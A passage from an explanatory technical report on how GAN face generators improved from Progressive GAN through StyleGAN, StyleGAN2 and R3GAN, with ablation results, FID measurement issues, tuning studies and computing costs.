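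They added the parts in only one order. Equalised learning rate might have helped less if added before minibatch standard deviation, or more if added before the change of batch size, but this cannot be determined from the table. They also ran the baseline themselves, following the published settings as closely as they could. That is normal practice, but they had more reason to tune their own system than the older one.

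The table gives one score per configuration and does not show how much scores vary between runs. On small photographs, Karras and colleagues' best run had an Inception score of 8.80, while ten runs averaged 8.56, and they admit that they had been lucky. The drop from 9.28 to 4.28 is probably too large to be luck, and the bedrooms show the same pattern, but smaller steps such as 8.07 to 7.04 are less certain.

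Sharma, Barratt and colleagues (2018) doubted that growing the layers was the important part of progressive growing. In *Improved Training with Curriculum GANs*, they argued that it helps to have a discriminator that gets stronger during training. Their generator made 64×64 images from the start, and five discriminators received those images at sizes from 4×4 to 64×64. The faces looked very similar to Progressive GAN's at that size, but they judged this by eye and discarded some especially bad images. They also did not go beyond 64×64, which DCGAN had already reached without any such steps. Their result is a reasonable argument about why progressive growing works, but it does not show that their simpler method could replace it at 1024×1024.

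The companion techniques could also be replaced. Huang and colleagues removed minibatch standard deviation, equalised learning rate and eight other features from StyleGAN2, a later Nvidia system that had already dropped progressive growing. On 256×256 faces, FID rose from 7.52 to 12.46, but training stayed stable at a much lower learning rate. A new loss and a more modern network design then brought FID down to 7.05 without restoring any of the ten features. Because they removed all ten together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed. It suggests that the 2017 techniques compensated for weaknesses in the losses and networks of the time, and that large faces do not require them.

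## StyleGAN and the measured effect of each of its parts

StyleGAN's faces are the same size as Progressive GAN's, so resolution cannot explain the improvement between them. Karras and colleagues first changed Progressive GAN's training settings, then redesigned its generator so that the latent code acts on every layer. They kept the discriminator and the step-by-step growth. Their ablation gives the FID after each change and shows that most of the improvement came from the new training settings.

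### How the style-based generator makes a face

Progressive GAN feeds the latent code into the first layer only, and each later layer works on the output of the one before it. StyleGAN's generator works like this:

1. Draw a latent code $z$ of 512 random numbers.
2. Pass $z$ through the mapping network, which has eight layers and turns it into another list of 512 numbers, $w$.
3. Start the picture from a 4×4 grid with 512 values in each cell. Training sets these values, and afterwards they are the same for every face.
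4. Send the grid through 18 layers, two for each size from 4×4 to 1024×1024. In each layer, add random noise and then rescale the features with numbers calculated from $w$.
5. Convert the final features into red, green and blue values.

Since the starting grid never changes, all differences between faces enter in step 4. The generator has 26.2 million weights, compared with 23.1 million in Progressive GAN.

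The rescaling is called adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN. It comes from style transfer, a technique for redrawing one picture in the style of another. For each feature map $x_i$ (the grid of values that one feature takes across the picture), the formula is

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the map. The scale $y_{s,i}$ and the offset $y_{b,i}$ come from $w$ through a simple formula that each layer learns for itself. Together, a layer's scales and offsets are its style.

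For example, a map with the values 2, 2, 6, 6 has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, so normalization turns it into −1, −1, 1, 1. A scale of 3 and an offset of 10 then give 7, 7, 13, 13. A map with the values 20, 20, 60, 60 ends up with the same numbers. Each AdaIN step therefore erases the strength that the previous style gave to a feature, and each style directly controls only one convolution.

The mapping network is there because $z$ has a fixed distribution. Karras and colleagues give the example of masculinity and hair length. If the training photographs include no long-haired men, the generator should not make any, so no region of $z$ can represent them. The other combinations have to fill the space, which bends the relation between $z$ and the two traits. A straight step through $z$ then tends to change both traits, a problem called entanglement. The distribution of $w$ is not fixed,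 so the mapping network can undo much of the bending.

Hair, stubble, freckles and pores have to look random. A generator without noise inputs must compute this randomness from the latent code, which uses up some of its capacity and often leaves repeating patterns. StyleGAN instead gives each layer its own grid of random values, one per pixel, and learns how strongly they affect each feature. Karras and colleagues generated the same face 100 times with different noise. The hair, outlines, parts of the background and reflections in the eyes varied, but identity and pose did not. Without noise, the faces had a featureless, "painterly" look.

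### What coarse, middle and fine layers control

Because every layer has its own style, a user can take some styles from one face and the rest from another. Karras and colleagues call this style mixing and use a grid of mixed faces to show what each group of layers does.

| Styles copied from the second face | Layers | What the new face takes from the second face |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse, 4×4 and 8×8 | 4 | Pose, general hairstyle, face shape, glasses |
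| Middle, 16×16 and 32×32 | 4 | Smaller facial features, hairstyle, open or closed eyes |
| Fine, 64×64 to 1024×1024 | 10 | Mainly colours and fine texture |

The training images had no labels for pose or glasses. The grid shows that the method can work, but not how often it does.

To make mixing more reliable, Karras and colleagues used two latent codes for 90% of the images during training, switching from one to the other at a random layer so that the generator could not depend on neighbouring layers having matching styles. They tested this by mixing up to four codes per image and calculating FID. With four codes, FID was 17.41 for a generator trained without mixing and 9.03 for one trained with it. With a single code, the scores were almost equal, at 4.42 and 4.40. This test measures how realistic the mixed faces are, not whether pose or colour came from the intended layers.

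### The ablation on two sets of faces

The FID scores for both sets of photographs are below. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Configuration | CelebA-HQ | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| A. Progressive GAN | 7.79 | 8.04 |
| B. Tuned training and smoother resampling | 6.11 | 5.25 |
| C. Mapping network and styles | 5.34 | 4.85 |
| D. Constant grid instead of the usual input | 5.07 | 4.88 |
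| E. Noise in every layer | 5.06 | 4.42 |
| F. Mixing during training | 5.17 | 4.40 |

Row B contains no style component. On FFHQ it combines several changes:

- The $\log D$ loss with the R1 penalty replaces the WGAN-GP loss.
- Training lasts for 25 million photographs instead of 12 million, counting repeats.
- The networks interpolate between pixels when they resize a picture, instead of repeating or simply averaging them.
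- Growth starts at 8×8 pixels.

On FFHQ, FID fell by 3.64, from 8.04 to 4.40, and row B accounts for 2.79 of that fall, or 77%. On CelebA-HQ, where Karras and colleagues kept the WGAN-GP loss because it gave better results, row B accounts for 1.68 of 2.62, or 64%. The table does not separate the effects of the loss, the longer training and the resampling, so it cannot show which mattered most.

The style components then lowered FID by 16% on FFHQ and 15% on CelebA-HQ. Karras and colleagues describe the improvement from row B to row E of their table as "almost 20%", but the scores in the table work out to 16% on FFHQ and 17% on CelebA-HQ.

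The parts had different effects on the two datasets. Noise was the most useful style component on FFHQ, with a gain of 0.46, but did almost nothing on CelebA-HQ. This may be because an enlarging network had supplied some of the fine detail in the CelebA-HQ portraits, leaving less random detail to imitate, but this is a guess. Mixing styles during training made results on CelebA-HQ slightly worse, although it makes style mixing work well after training.

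A part's share of the gain also depends on when it joins the system. Karras and colleagues trained both kinds of generator on FFHQ with and without a mapping network:

| | No mapping network | Eight-layer mapping network |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional generator (row B) | 5.25 | 4.87 |
| Style-based generator | 5.06 | 4.40 |

Adding the mapping network first lowers FID by 0.38, and adding the rest of the style-based design then lowers it by another 0.47. In the opposite order, the rest of the design lowers FID by only 0.19 and the mapping network lowers it by 0.66. The mapping network therefore accounts for 45% or 78% of the total gain, depending on the order. A traditional generator with a mapping network scores almost the same as row C, so AdaIN probably contributed little to that row's gain on FFHQ.

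The 77% for tuning has the same weakness. Karras and colleagues published no score for a style-based generator with the old training settings, and the design might have accounted for a larger share if they had added it first.

### Why Progressive GAN has two scores on the same photographs

Progressive GAN has an FID of 7.79 on CelebA-HQ in this table, but Karras and colleagues reported 7.30 in the 2017 paper. Neither paper explains the gap. In 2017 they wrote only that they used 50,000 images. For StyleGAN they drew 50,000 images at random from the training set and reported the lowest FID from training. CelebA-HQ has 30,000 photographs, so a sample of 50,000 must contain repeats or mirrored copies.

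FID depends on the number of images and on the copy of the Inception-v3 network used to compute it. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) reports scores for a single StyleGAN2 generator trained on FFHQ. The generator scored 11.65 with 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images, 8.31 with 10,000 of each, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. Replacing the usual copy of Inception-v3 with the one from another software library lowered the score from 5.30 to 3.69.

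Small samples raise FID because chance differences between them add to the distance. If each image had a single feature with a standard deviation of 1, two samples of 100 images from the same distribution would have an average FID of about 0.03, although the true distance is 0. Inception-v3 produces 2,048 features, so the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries to estimate, and the error is much larger.

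Using the same sample size for every generator does not fully solve the problem, because the size of this error differs between generators. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) compared two DCGANs with the same design and found that which one scored better depended on the number of images. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites an artificial example in which two distributions are consistently ranked in the wrong order even with 50,000 samples.

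Both Nvidia scores come from 50,000 images, so sample size probably does not explain the 0.49 gap between them. A different training run or a different choice of real images is more likely. Among the style components, only the mapping network and styles in row C changed the CelebA-HQ score by more than this gap. If the ablation had started from 7.30, tuning would account for 56% of the improvement instead of 64%. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for judging small improvements. The steps of 0.02 and 0.03 on FFHQ are also too small to interpret, even though they come from one table, because repeated scoring of the same trained StyleGAN2 generator gave a standard deviation of 0.04.

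### Truncation

Unusual faces are rare in the training photographs, so a generator learns them badly. Truncation avoids them by moving each code towards the average:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average of $w$ over many random codes, and $\psi$ sets how much of the difference from the average remains. If one of the 512 numbers in $w$ averages 2 and a particular face has 5, then $\psi = 0.7$ gives 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.1. At $\psi = 1$ nothing changes, and at $\psi = 0$ every code gives the same average-looking face. Negative values of $\psi$ produce an opposite face, which often differs in viewpoint, age, hair length, glasses and gender.

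In the main grid of StyleGAN faces, Karras and colleagues set the truncation parameter $\psi$ to 0.7 for the layers from 4×4 to 32×32 and applied no truncation to the finer layers. Pose and face shape therefore stay closer to the average, while skin and hair keep their full variety. None of the FID scores in the ablation use truncation.

The uncurated StyleGAN2 faces from the following year use stronger truncation, with $\psi = 0.5$ in all layers, which explains part of the visible difference between the two papers' faces.

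### Perceptual path length

FID does not measure whether a user can change a face in a predictable way. Karras and colleagues therefore introduced perceptual path length, which measures how abruptly the picture changes when the code moves a little. For StyleGAN it is

$$l_W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\big(g(w_t),\, g(w_{t+\epsilon})\big)\right]$$

where $w_t$ is a point on the straight line between two random codes in $w$, $g$ is the part of the generator that draws the picture, and $\epsilon$ is a step of 0.0001. The distance $d$ compares the two pictures through an image classifier's features, weighted to agree with people's judgements of similarity. The researchers crop the pictures to the face and average over 100,000 pairs. A low value means that small steps in the code produce small, even changes.

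The StyleGAN paper also measures separability, which is more closely related to control. For each of 40 traits, such as male or female, a classifier labels generated faces, and a program looks for a flat boundary that divides the faces' codes into the same two groups. A score of 1 means that the boundaries predict every label, and higher scores are worse.

| Generator trained on FFHQ | FID | Path length | Path length near the ends of the line | Separability |
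|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, measured in $z$ | 5.25 | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Traditional with mapping network, measured in $w$ | 4.87 | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
| Style-based without noise (row D) | 4.88 | 446.2 | 376.6 | 3.61 |
| With noise (row E) | 4.42 | 200.5 | 160.6 | 3.54 |
| With mixing (row F) | 4.40 | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |

Adding styles improved separability but did not yet shorten the perceptual path length. Adding noise then cut the path length by more than half, probably because $w$ no longer had to encode the random placement of hairs. Mixing styles during training improved control over separate layers but made the path longer again, so smoothness and control are related but not the same.

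Adding the mapping network to the traditional generator made the original code $z$ much harder to work with, raising its path length from 412.0 to 896.2 and its separability score from 10.78 to 170.29. These measures improved only in $w$, as the researchers' explanation of entanglement predicts. Path length rose slowly late in training while FID was still falling, so longer training made the faces match the photographs better but the latent space somewhat less smooth.

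### Droplets and stuck teeth

Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) introduced StyleGAN2 in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* and examined two faults in the original StyleGAN. One was a blob that looked like a drop of water. It appeared in the feature maps of nearly all images from 64×64 upwards and grew stronger at higher resolutions, even when it was hard to see in the finished face.

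"Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN" traced the blob in StyleGAN's images to AdaIN. AdaIN normalizes each feature map separately, which removes the strength of each feature relative to the others, and that information may be useful. A generator can get around this by putting a very large value in one small spot. For example, if a map has 10,000 positions with values of 1 or −1 and one of them becomes 1,000, the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 10, so normalization shrinks the ordinary values to about a tenth. The generator can therefore control the strength of the rest of the map by changing the size of that one value.

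Two observations support this explanation. The blobs disappeared when the researchers removed the normalization, and the rare images without a blob, perhaps one in a thousand, were badly corrupted.

Removing normalization altogether would have sacrificed the separate control of each layer. StyleGAN2 instead applies the style to the weights of the convolution and then rescales those weights:

$$w'_{ijk} = s_i\,w_{ijk}, \qquad w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (w'_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

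In this formula, $w$ stands for a convolution's weights, not the latent code, $s_i$ is the style's scale for input feature $i$, $j$ indexes the output features, and $k$ indexes the positions in the small grid of weights. With scales of 1, two weights of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8. Scales of 10 give the same result, so a style cannot make the whole signal stronger. Scales of 2 and 1 give 0.83 and 0.55, which changes the balance between the features. This method, called weight demodulation, uses the expected average strength of the output instead of measuring the actual map, so a spike in the map no longer affects the rest of the picture.

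The other fault came from progressive growing. When a face turned in a video, its teeth or eyes could stay in place and then jump to a new position. Karras and colleagues believe this happens because each resolution is the final output for part of the training, so its layers must produce the sharpest detail possible at that size. The layers keep doing so after the network grows, which ties details to fixed positions. As evidence, they show that the intermediate layers of StyleGAN have sharper patterns than those of StyleGAN2. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison supports the explanation but does not show that progressive growing alone caused the difference.

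StyleGAN2 therefore trains all its layers from the start. Its generator produces a small colour picture at each resolution, enlarges it and adds the next one, much like LAPGAN but with a single discriminator. In measurements of how much each resolution contributed to the final picture, the small sizes dominated early in training and the larger ones took over later, so training still moved from coarse to fine without a forced schedule.

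### The StyleGAN2 ablation

The next table adds two measures on FFHQ. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble the training photographs, and recall is the share of those photographs that the generator could produce. Higher is better for both.

| Configuration | FID | Path length | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. StyleGAN | 4.40 | 212.1 | 0.721 | 0.399 |
| B. Weight demodulation | 4.39 | 175.4 | 0.702 | 0.425 |
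| C. Penalties calculated less often | 4.38 | 158.0 | 0.719 | 0.427 |
| D. Path length penalty | 4.34 | 122.5 | 0.715 | 0.418 |
| E. No progressive growing, new network designs | 3.31 | 124.5 | 0.705 | 0.449 |
| F. Larger networks (StyleGAN2) | 2.84 | 145.0 | 0.689 | 0.492 |
| Row A with larger networks | 3.98 | 199.2 | 0.716 | 0.422 |

(The path length in row A is higher than the 195.9 in the earlier table because the researchers now measured the whole picture instead of a crop.)

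The blobs appeared in nearly every image and many viewers had noticed them, but removing them improved FID, the field's standard score, by only 0.01. Rows B to D together account for 4% of the gain in FID, row E for 66% and row F for 30%.

Row E both removes progressive growing and changes the network layouts, but another test helps to separate the two effects. The researchers tried nine combinations of generator and discriminator layouts without progressive growing. StyleGAN's original layout scored an FID of 4.32, close to row D's 4.34, but its path length was 265, more than twice row D's. Removing progressive growing therefore did not worsen FID but probably made the generator less smooth. The new generator layout brought path length back down, and together with a discriminator that has shortcut connections between layers it lowered FID to 3.31. By 2019, progressive growing, which had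 made megapixel faces possible, was no longer needed to match the photographs.

The faces from row E fell short of their stated resolution because they were effectively sharpened 512×512 images, lacking some of the pixel-level detail of the photographs. Row F fixed this by doubling the number of features in the layers from 64×64 upwards, which added 22% to the generator's weights. The same change lowered the FID of the original StyleGAN by 0.42 and that of the nearly finished StyleGAN2 by 0.47, so the order in which this change was added made little difference.

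The path length penalty in row D asks that a step of a given size in the latent code always change the picture by about the same amount:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,y}\left(\lVert J_w^T y \rVert_2 - a\right)^2$$

$J_w$ describes how each pixel responds to each number in the code, $y$ is a picture of random noise, and $a$ is a running average of the measured lengths. Karras and colleagues added the path length penalty because low path length seemed to go with well-formed images. They compared two generators of cat pictures, both with an FID of 8.53 and nearly the same precision and recall. The one with a path length of 387 produced cat-shaped animals more often than the one with a path length of 924. They suggest that FID doesn't reflect this difference because its classifier relies more on texture than on shape.

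The penalty made results worse on photographs of cars, raising FID from 2.83 to 3.43, but it also made it easier to trace images to the generator. Given a picture, a program can search for the input code that makes the generator reproduce it. This worked almost perfectly for StyleGAN2's own faces and visibly failed for real photographs, so an investigator with access to the generator could usually tell whether it had made a given face.

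FID can be misleading for faces too. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* compared StyleGAN2 with a GAN whose discriminator used a classifier trained on ImageNet, the labelled photographs that Inception-v3 was also trained on. The two had similar FID and recall, but the second GAN produced many more distorted faces. StyleGAN2 scored clearly better when the same measure was calculated with a network not trained on ImageNet.

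None of StyleGAN's special parts turned out to be necessary for a good FID. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline*, Huang and colleagues removed ten features without a lasting loss in FID. These included the mapping network, the styles, the noise inputs, the mixing and the path length penalty. But FID does not measure the control that the removed parts offered. Without separate styles for each layer, a user cannot mix two faces in the way described above.

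The ablation tables also leave out most of the computing behind the results. The StyleGAN2 project used about 132 megawatt-hours of electricity and the equivalent of 51 years on one graphics processor. Training the final face generator took 0.68 megawatt-hours, about 0.5% of the total. Roughly half of the electricity went into early exploration and another quarter into refining the ideas, so a rival method would need similar tuning for a fair comparison.

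## Comparisons that hold computing, data and tuning equal

A new GAN is usually trained with more computing, different photographs and more careful tuning than earlier GANs, so a better score does not prove that the new idea caused the improvement. Researchers at Google tried to separate these causes in two large studies by giving competing methods the same photographs and the same number of tuning attempts. They did not test Progressive GAN or StyleGAN, but they tested the Wasserstein loss, the $\log D$ loss and the gradient penalty, all of which Nvidia used.

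### Seven GANs with the same number of attempts

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven GANs that differ mainly in their loss functions, along with a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild images and has no discriminator. The GANs all used the same network design, similar to DCGAN's, except that BEGAN needs an autoencoder as its discriminator.

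Every GAN has hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that people choose before training. Lucic and colleagues searched for good ones in the same way for every model:

1. Draw 100 random combinations of settings from wide ranges and train the model once with each.
2. Calculate FID every five passes through the photographs and keep the best score of each run.
3. Take the winning combination and train it 50 more times from different random starting weights.
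4. Report the average FID and its standard deviation, leaving out failed runs and other outliers.

Repeating the whole study would take about 6.85 years on one graphics processor. These are the scores for celebrity faces and, for comparison, handwritten digits (lower is better):

| Model | CelebA faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 30.0 ± 1.0 | 20.3 ± 5.0 |
| BEGAN | 38.9 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
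| Wasserstein GAN with clipping | 41.3 ± 2.0 | 6.7 ± 0.4 |
| DRAGAN ($\log D$ loss with a gradient penalty near the photographs) | 42.3 ± 3.0 | 7.6 ± 0.4 |
| LSGAN (squared-error loss) | 53.9 ± 2.8 | 7.8 ± 0.6 |
| $\log D$ loss from 2014 | 55.0 ± 3.3 | 6.8 ± 0.5 |
| Minimax loss from 2014 | 65.6 ± 4.2 | 9.8 ± 0.9 |
| Variational autoencoder | 85.7 ± 3.8 | 23.8 ± 0.6 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most models can reach "similar scores with enough hyperparameter optimization and random restarts". The face scores do not fit that conclusion well, because WGAN-GP is 25 points ahead of the $\log D$ loss, far more than the variation between runs. Their other conclusion, that no GAN consistently beat the $\log D$ loss, is easier to defend, because WGAN-GP had the worst score of any GAN on digits. The face scores matter more for the history of generated faces, and they were better with WGAN-GP,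 the loss that Progressive GAN mostly used.

Tuning had an even larger effect than the choice of loss. With its recommended settings, the Wasserstein GAN with clipping scored 97.9 on CelebA, and after the search it scored 41.3. That gain of about 57 points exceeds the 36 points between the best and worst GANs in the table. (The recommended settings came from work with other networks, so they had a handicap here.)

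The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that a random choice of settings gives method A an FID anywhere from 40 to 100 and method B one from 50 to 110, with all values equally likely. The best of $k$ attempts then averages

$$\text{lowest possible FID} + \frac{60}{k+1}$$

With two attempts A averages 60, and with nine attempts B averages 56. B would look better in a paper, although A is 10 points better whenever both get the same number of attempts. Lucic and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods' scores at each budget, not only their best scores.

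They also tried a smaller search, with 50 combinations of settings drawn from narrower ranges that had worked on small pictures of clothing. The ranges for the $\log D$ loss also worked well on other kinds of picture, while those for the Wasserstein GAN with clipping worked less well. A researcher with little computing power might therefore reasonably prefer the older $\log D$ loss.

The study kept the network design fixed, so it did not test progressive growing or styles. Lucic and colleagues warned that larger networks and higher resolutions might produce bigger differences between methods.

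### Losses, normalization and network designs at 128×128

Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, used harder pictures, including CelebA-HQ faces at 128×128 pixels. They compared three main losses and two network designs, one in the style of DCGAN and one built from residual blocks, in which shortcut connections carry a layer's input past the layer. They also compared ways of restraining the discriminator, including spectral normalization. This method divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch an input, so if a layer can at most triple the length of its input, its weights are divided by 3. Spectral normalization limits how steep the discriminator's scores can get, much as a gradient penalty does, but takes less computing.

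The researchers started with 24 combinations of settings that had worked in earlier papers and trained a GAN five times with each. A search program then proposed 240 more, using the scores as they came in.

The residual network had a clear advantage over the DCGAN-style network on faces only when nothing restrained the discriminator. In that case, its FID was 43.7, against 66.4 for the DCGAN-style network (medians of five runs with the best settings from earlier papers). Spectral normalization lowered the DCGAN-style network's FID to 31.1, and layer normalization, which rescales the features of each image separately, lowered the residual network's to 32.5.

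This is good evidence that an idea can matter beyond tuning, since all the versions were tuned over the same 24 combinations. No particular technique was essential, though, because a gradient penalty also brought the DCGAN-style network to 31.1. Batch normalization in the discriminator, one of DCGAN's rules, made results worse.

Kurach and colleagues recommend the $\log D$ loss with spectral normalization when computing is limited, and adding a gradient penalty when there is computing to spare. The loss dates from 2014 but was still a sensible default in 2018, when Nvidia returned to it for StyleGAN's FFHQ faces. Their scores are much higher than Nvidia's, partly because they used only 3,000 generated images and 3,000 photographs. Even two sets of real photographs of that size score 12.6 against each other.

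### Weak baselines

A researcher who runs an old method carelessly can, even without meaning to, make almost any new one look good. Kurach and colleagues describe an "embarrassingly large gap between a good implementation and a bad implementation", and papers often leave out details needed to rebuild a network. Different ways of calculating FID can change a score by more than 10%. *StudioGAN* (2022) presents a software library for rebuilding 30 existing GANs from shared parts, which removes some of these differences.

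Scores for BigGAN, a 2018 GAN for many kinds of object, show how much a baseline can matter. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) collected published FID scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. BigGAN's original FID was 14.73. Later researchers tuned it to 8.47 and then reached 6.40 with a new loss. The new loss seems to gain 8.33 points over the original score, but it gains only 2.07 over the tuned baseline. If everyone calculated FID the same way, tuning accounts for three quarters of the apparent gain.

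Good baselines take a lot of computation. Karras and colleagues used 251 training runs and about 12 years of processor time to set up theirs. That was more processor time than Lucic and colleagues needed for their whole comparison, even though Karras's team had newer chips. Karras and colleagues also found that the best strength for the R1 penalty ranged from 0.01 to 10 depending on the dataset and image size, so a value tuned for one set of photographs can be a thousand times too high or too low for another.

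### Hardware and training time

A GPU-day is one graphics processor (GPU) running for one day. The final training runs of the large face generators grew steadily by this measure:

| System | Image size | Processors and time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, 2017 | 1024×1024 | 8 Tesla V100s, 4 days | 32 |
| StyleGAN, 2018 | 1024×1024 | 8 Tesla V100s, about a week | about 56 |
| StyleGAN2, 2019 | 1024×1024 | 8 Tesla V100s, 9 days | 72 |

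StyleGAN's training time is consistent with the speed that Karras and colleagues measured a year later. At 37 images per second, training on 25 million images takes 7.8 days, and the full run should be shorter because the early stages of progressive growing run faster.

StyleGAN took 75% more GPU-days to train than Progressive GAN and processed roughly twice as many photographs during training. Its ablation does not isolate the effect of the longer training.

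Ideas and computing also affect each other. After dropping progressive growing and changing the network layouts, Karras and colleagues could train at 61 images per second instead of 37. They then enlarged the generator and discriminator, which lowered the speed to 31, a little below the original speed. The larger networks improved FID, but they would have taken considerably longer to train without the faster design.

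Nvidia released the V100 in 2017, so the GANs of 2014 and 2015 must have run on older, slower chips that did less computing per day. The amount of training done in a GPU-day can also vary on the same chip. In 2020, Karras and colleagues sped up training by about 60%, with virtually identical results, by storing some numbers with fewer digits. That speedup would cut a training run from 56 GPU-days to 35.

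A fair comparison of computing would therefore count arithmetic operations for images of the same size and include discarded runs. The discarded runs matter most, as the 51 years of processor time spent on StyleGAN2 illustrate. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) reports about 92 years for StyleGAN3.

Another approach is to retrain the old designs on modern chips. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), a DCGAN with 5 million weights trained on photographs of skin lesions in 0.9 hours, while StyleGAN2, with 59 million, took 2.8 hours to reach its best FID. That threefold gap is weak evidence about training times for megapixel faces, but the same method would work for them.

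### The number of photographs

Karras and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size in 2020. They shrank the FFHQ faces to 256×256 pixels, trained StyleGAN2 on random subsets of the 70,000 photographs, and always calculated FID against all 70,000. At first, every run improved at the same rate. Then FID began to rise, and it did so earlier with fewer photographs.

The cause was overfitting in the discriminator. It learned to recognise individual training photographs, and its scores for real faces outside the training set moved towards its scores for generated ones. Its gradient then no longer helped the generator make better faces.

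*A Comprehensive Survey on Data-Efficient GANs in Image Generation* (2022) lists an FID of 49.68 for StyleGAN2 trained on 5,000 photographs and 100.16 on 1,000. Huang and colleagues (2025) report 3.78 with the full dataset at this resolution, though the runs may differ in other ways. Karras and colleagues say that quality and variety were generally poor below 30,000 photographs. They also found that adding a mirrored copy of every photograph helped almost as much as doubling the dataset, so models in two papers that both use FFHQ may have been trained on effectively different amounts of data.

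Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) counters overfitting by randomly altering both photographs and generated images before the discriminator receives them, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. This makes it harder for the discriminator to memorise particular pictures. ADA alters images more often when the discriminator's scores for training photographs suggest overfitting.

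The generator doesn't learn to make rotated faces, provided that the program leaves enough images unrotated. If the program rotates 80% of images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability, then 20% + 80%/4 = 40% of the photographs stay upright and 20% point in each other direction. A generator that made sideways faces would produce a different mixture, which the discriminator could detect. If the program rotated every image, all four directions would be equally common and the discriminator could no longer tell which way up a face should be.

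With ADA, FID fell from 49.68 to 10.96 for 5,000 photographs and from 100.16 to 21.29 for 1,000. The score for 1,000 is about what a program would get by copying those photographs at random, so FID cannot measure any further improvement at that size. With the full dataset and its mirrored copies, the same kinds of alteration made results worse. The benefit of these alterations therefore depends on how much data there is, so a single figure for "the share due to data" would be misleading.

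More training photographs cannot explain the improvement in the face progression image, because DCGAN used roughly 350,000 faces and 70,000 were enough for StyleGAN. StyleGAN's photographs were much larger, however, so its dataset contained about 51 times as many pixel values (220 billion against 4.3 billion).

### R3GAN, a test in hindsight

Huang and colleagues' experiment with StyleGAN2 also compares systems of roughly equal size after equal training, on FFHQ at 256×256. They removed ten parts, ranging from the mapping network and the styles to minor ones such as normalizing the latent code and calculating penalties less often, then rebuilt the system in steps as R3GAN. They kept both networks at roughly the same number of weights as StyleGAN2's and stopped each run after 5 million photographs, counting repeats.

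| Version | Photographs processed | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 5 million | 7.52 |
| Ten parts removed | 5 million | 12.46 |
| New loss added | 5 million | 11.65 |
| Residual blocks added | 5 million | 9.95 |
| Wider layers at the same network size (R3GAN) | 5 million | 7.05 |
| R3GAN with its own tuned settings | 200 million | 2.75 |
| StyleGAN2, score used for comparison | Not stated | 3.78 |

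The new loss scores each generated image by comparison with a photograph, and it penalises the discriminator's gradient at both real and generated images. In the digit test, which has 1,000 possible combinations, training broke down early with only the R1 penalty that StyleGAN used. With penalties at both real and generated images, the classic loss covered 693 combinations and the new loss all 1,000.

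On faces, the stable loss alone improved FID by 0.81, and the changes to the networks improved it by 4.60. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made those changes possible. The experiment cannot confirm this, because they did not train the new networks on faces with the old loss.

With equal network size and training length, R3GAN scored 6% better than StyleGAN2. The published gap of 27% (2.75 against 3.78) is weaker evidence, because Huang and colleagues tuned R3GAN and trained it for about three weeks on eight GPUs (168 GPU-days) but do not describe how much effort went into the StyleGAN2 score. Longer training and tuning improved R3GAN's score from 7.05 to 2.75, about nine times its lead over StyleGAN2 at equal training length.

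R3GAN shows only that other techniques can replace StyleGAN's parts at 256×256. It does not show that those parts were useless in 2018, since the plain version without them was much worse until the replacements were added.

### How firmly each cause can be sized

None of these researchers tuned the complete face generators of 2014, 2015, 2017 and 2018 with the same hyperparameter search on the same photographs, so any percentage of the progress credited to ideas would be unreliable. The evidence is much stronger for some causes of the progress than for others.

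| Cause | Main evidence | How firmly it can be sized |
|---|---|---|
| Restraining the discriminator | FID on faces fell from 66.4 to 31.1 with equal settings (Kurach and colleagues) | Firmly, at 128×128 |
| Loss function | 30.0 to 65.6 on faces, in a different order on digits (Lucic and colleagues) | Fairly firmly for one network design |
| Tuning | 97.9 to 41.3 for one GAN on faces (Lucic and colleagues) | Often large, but different for each system |
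| Network design and progressive growing | Nvidia's own ablations; 11.65 to 7.05 in R3GAN (Huang and colleagues) | Clearly helpful, but the size depends on what else is in the system |
| Computing | 32 GPU-days in 2017, about 56 in 2018 | The amount is known, its separate effect on FID is not |
| Number of photographs | 49.68 with 5,000 faces, 3.78 with all of FFHQ | Firmly for StyleGAN2 at 256×256; not a cause of the gains after DCGAN |

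## Face datasets and what the models could not do outside them

The five face GANs of 2014 to 2018 trained on five different collections of photographs. At best, a GAN reproduces the distribution of its training photographs, so each collection limited the faces its generator could make. Researchers built two of the collections for face recognition and three for face generation.

| Collection | GAN trained on it | Faces | Size of the images | Original purpose |
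|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto Face Database | Original GAN, 2014 | 102,236 or 112,234 | 48×48, grey | Recognising expressions |
| DCGAN's web faces | DCGAN, 2015 | About 350,000 | Not stated | Generating faces |
| CelebA | CoGAN, 2016 | 202,599 | 43×55 to 6732×8984 in the original files | Recognising attributes such as glasses |
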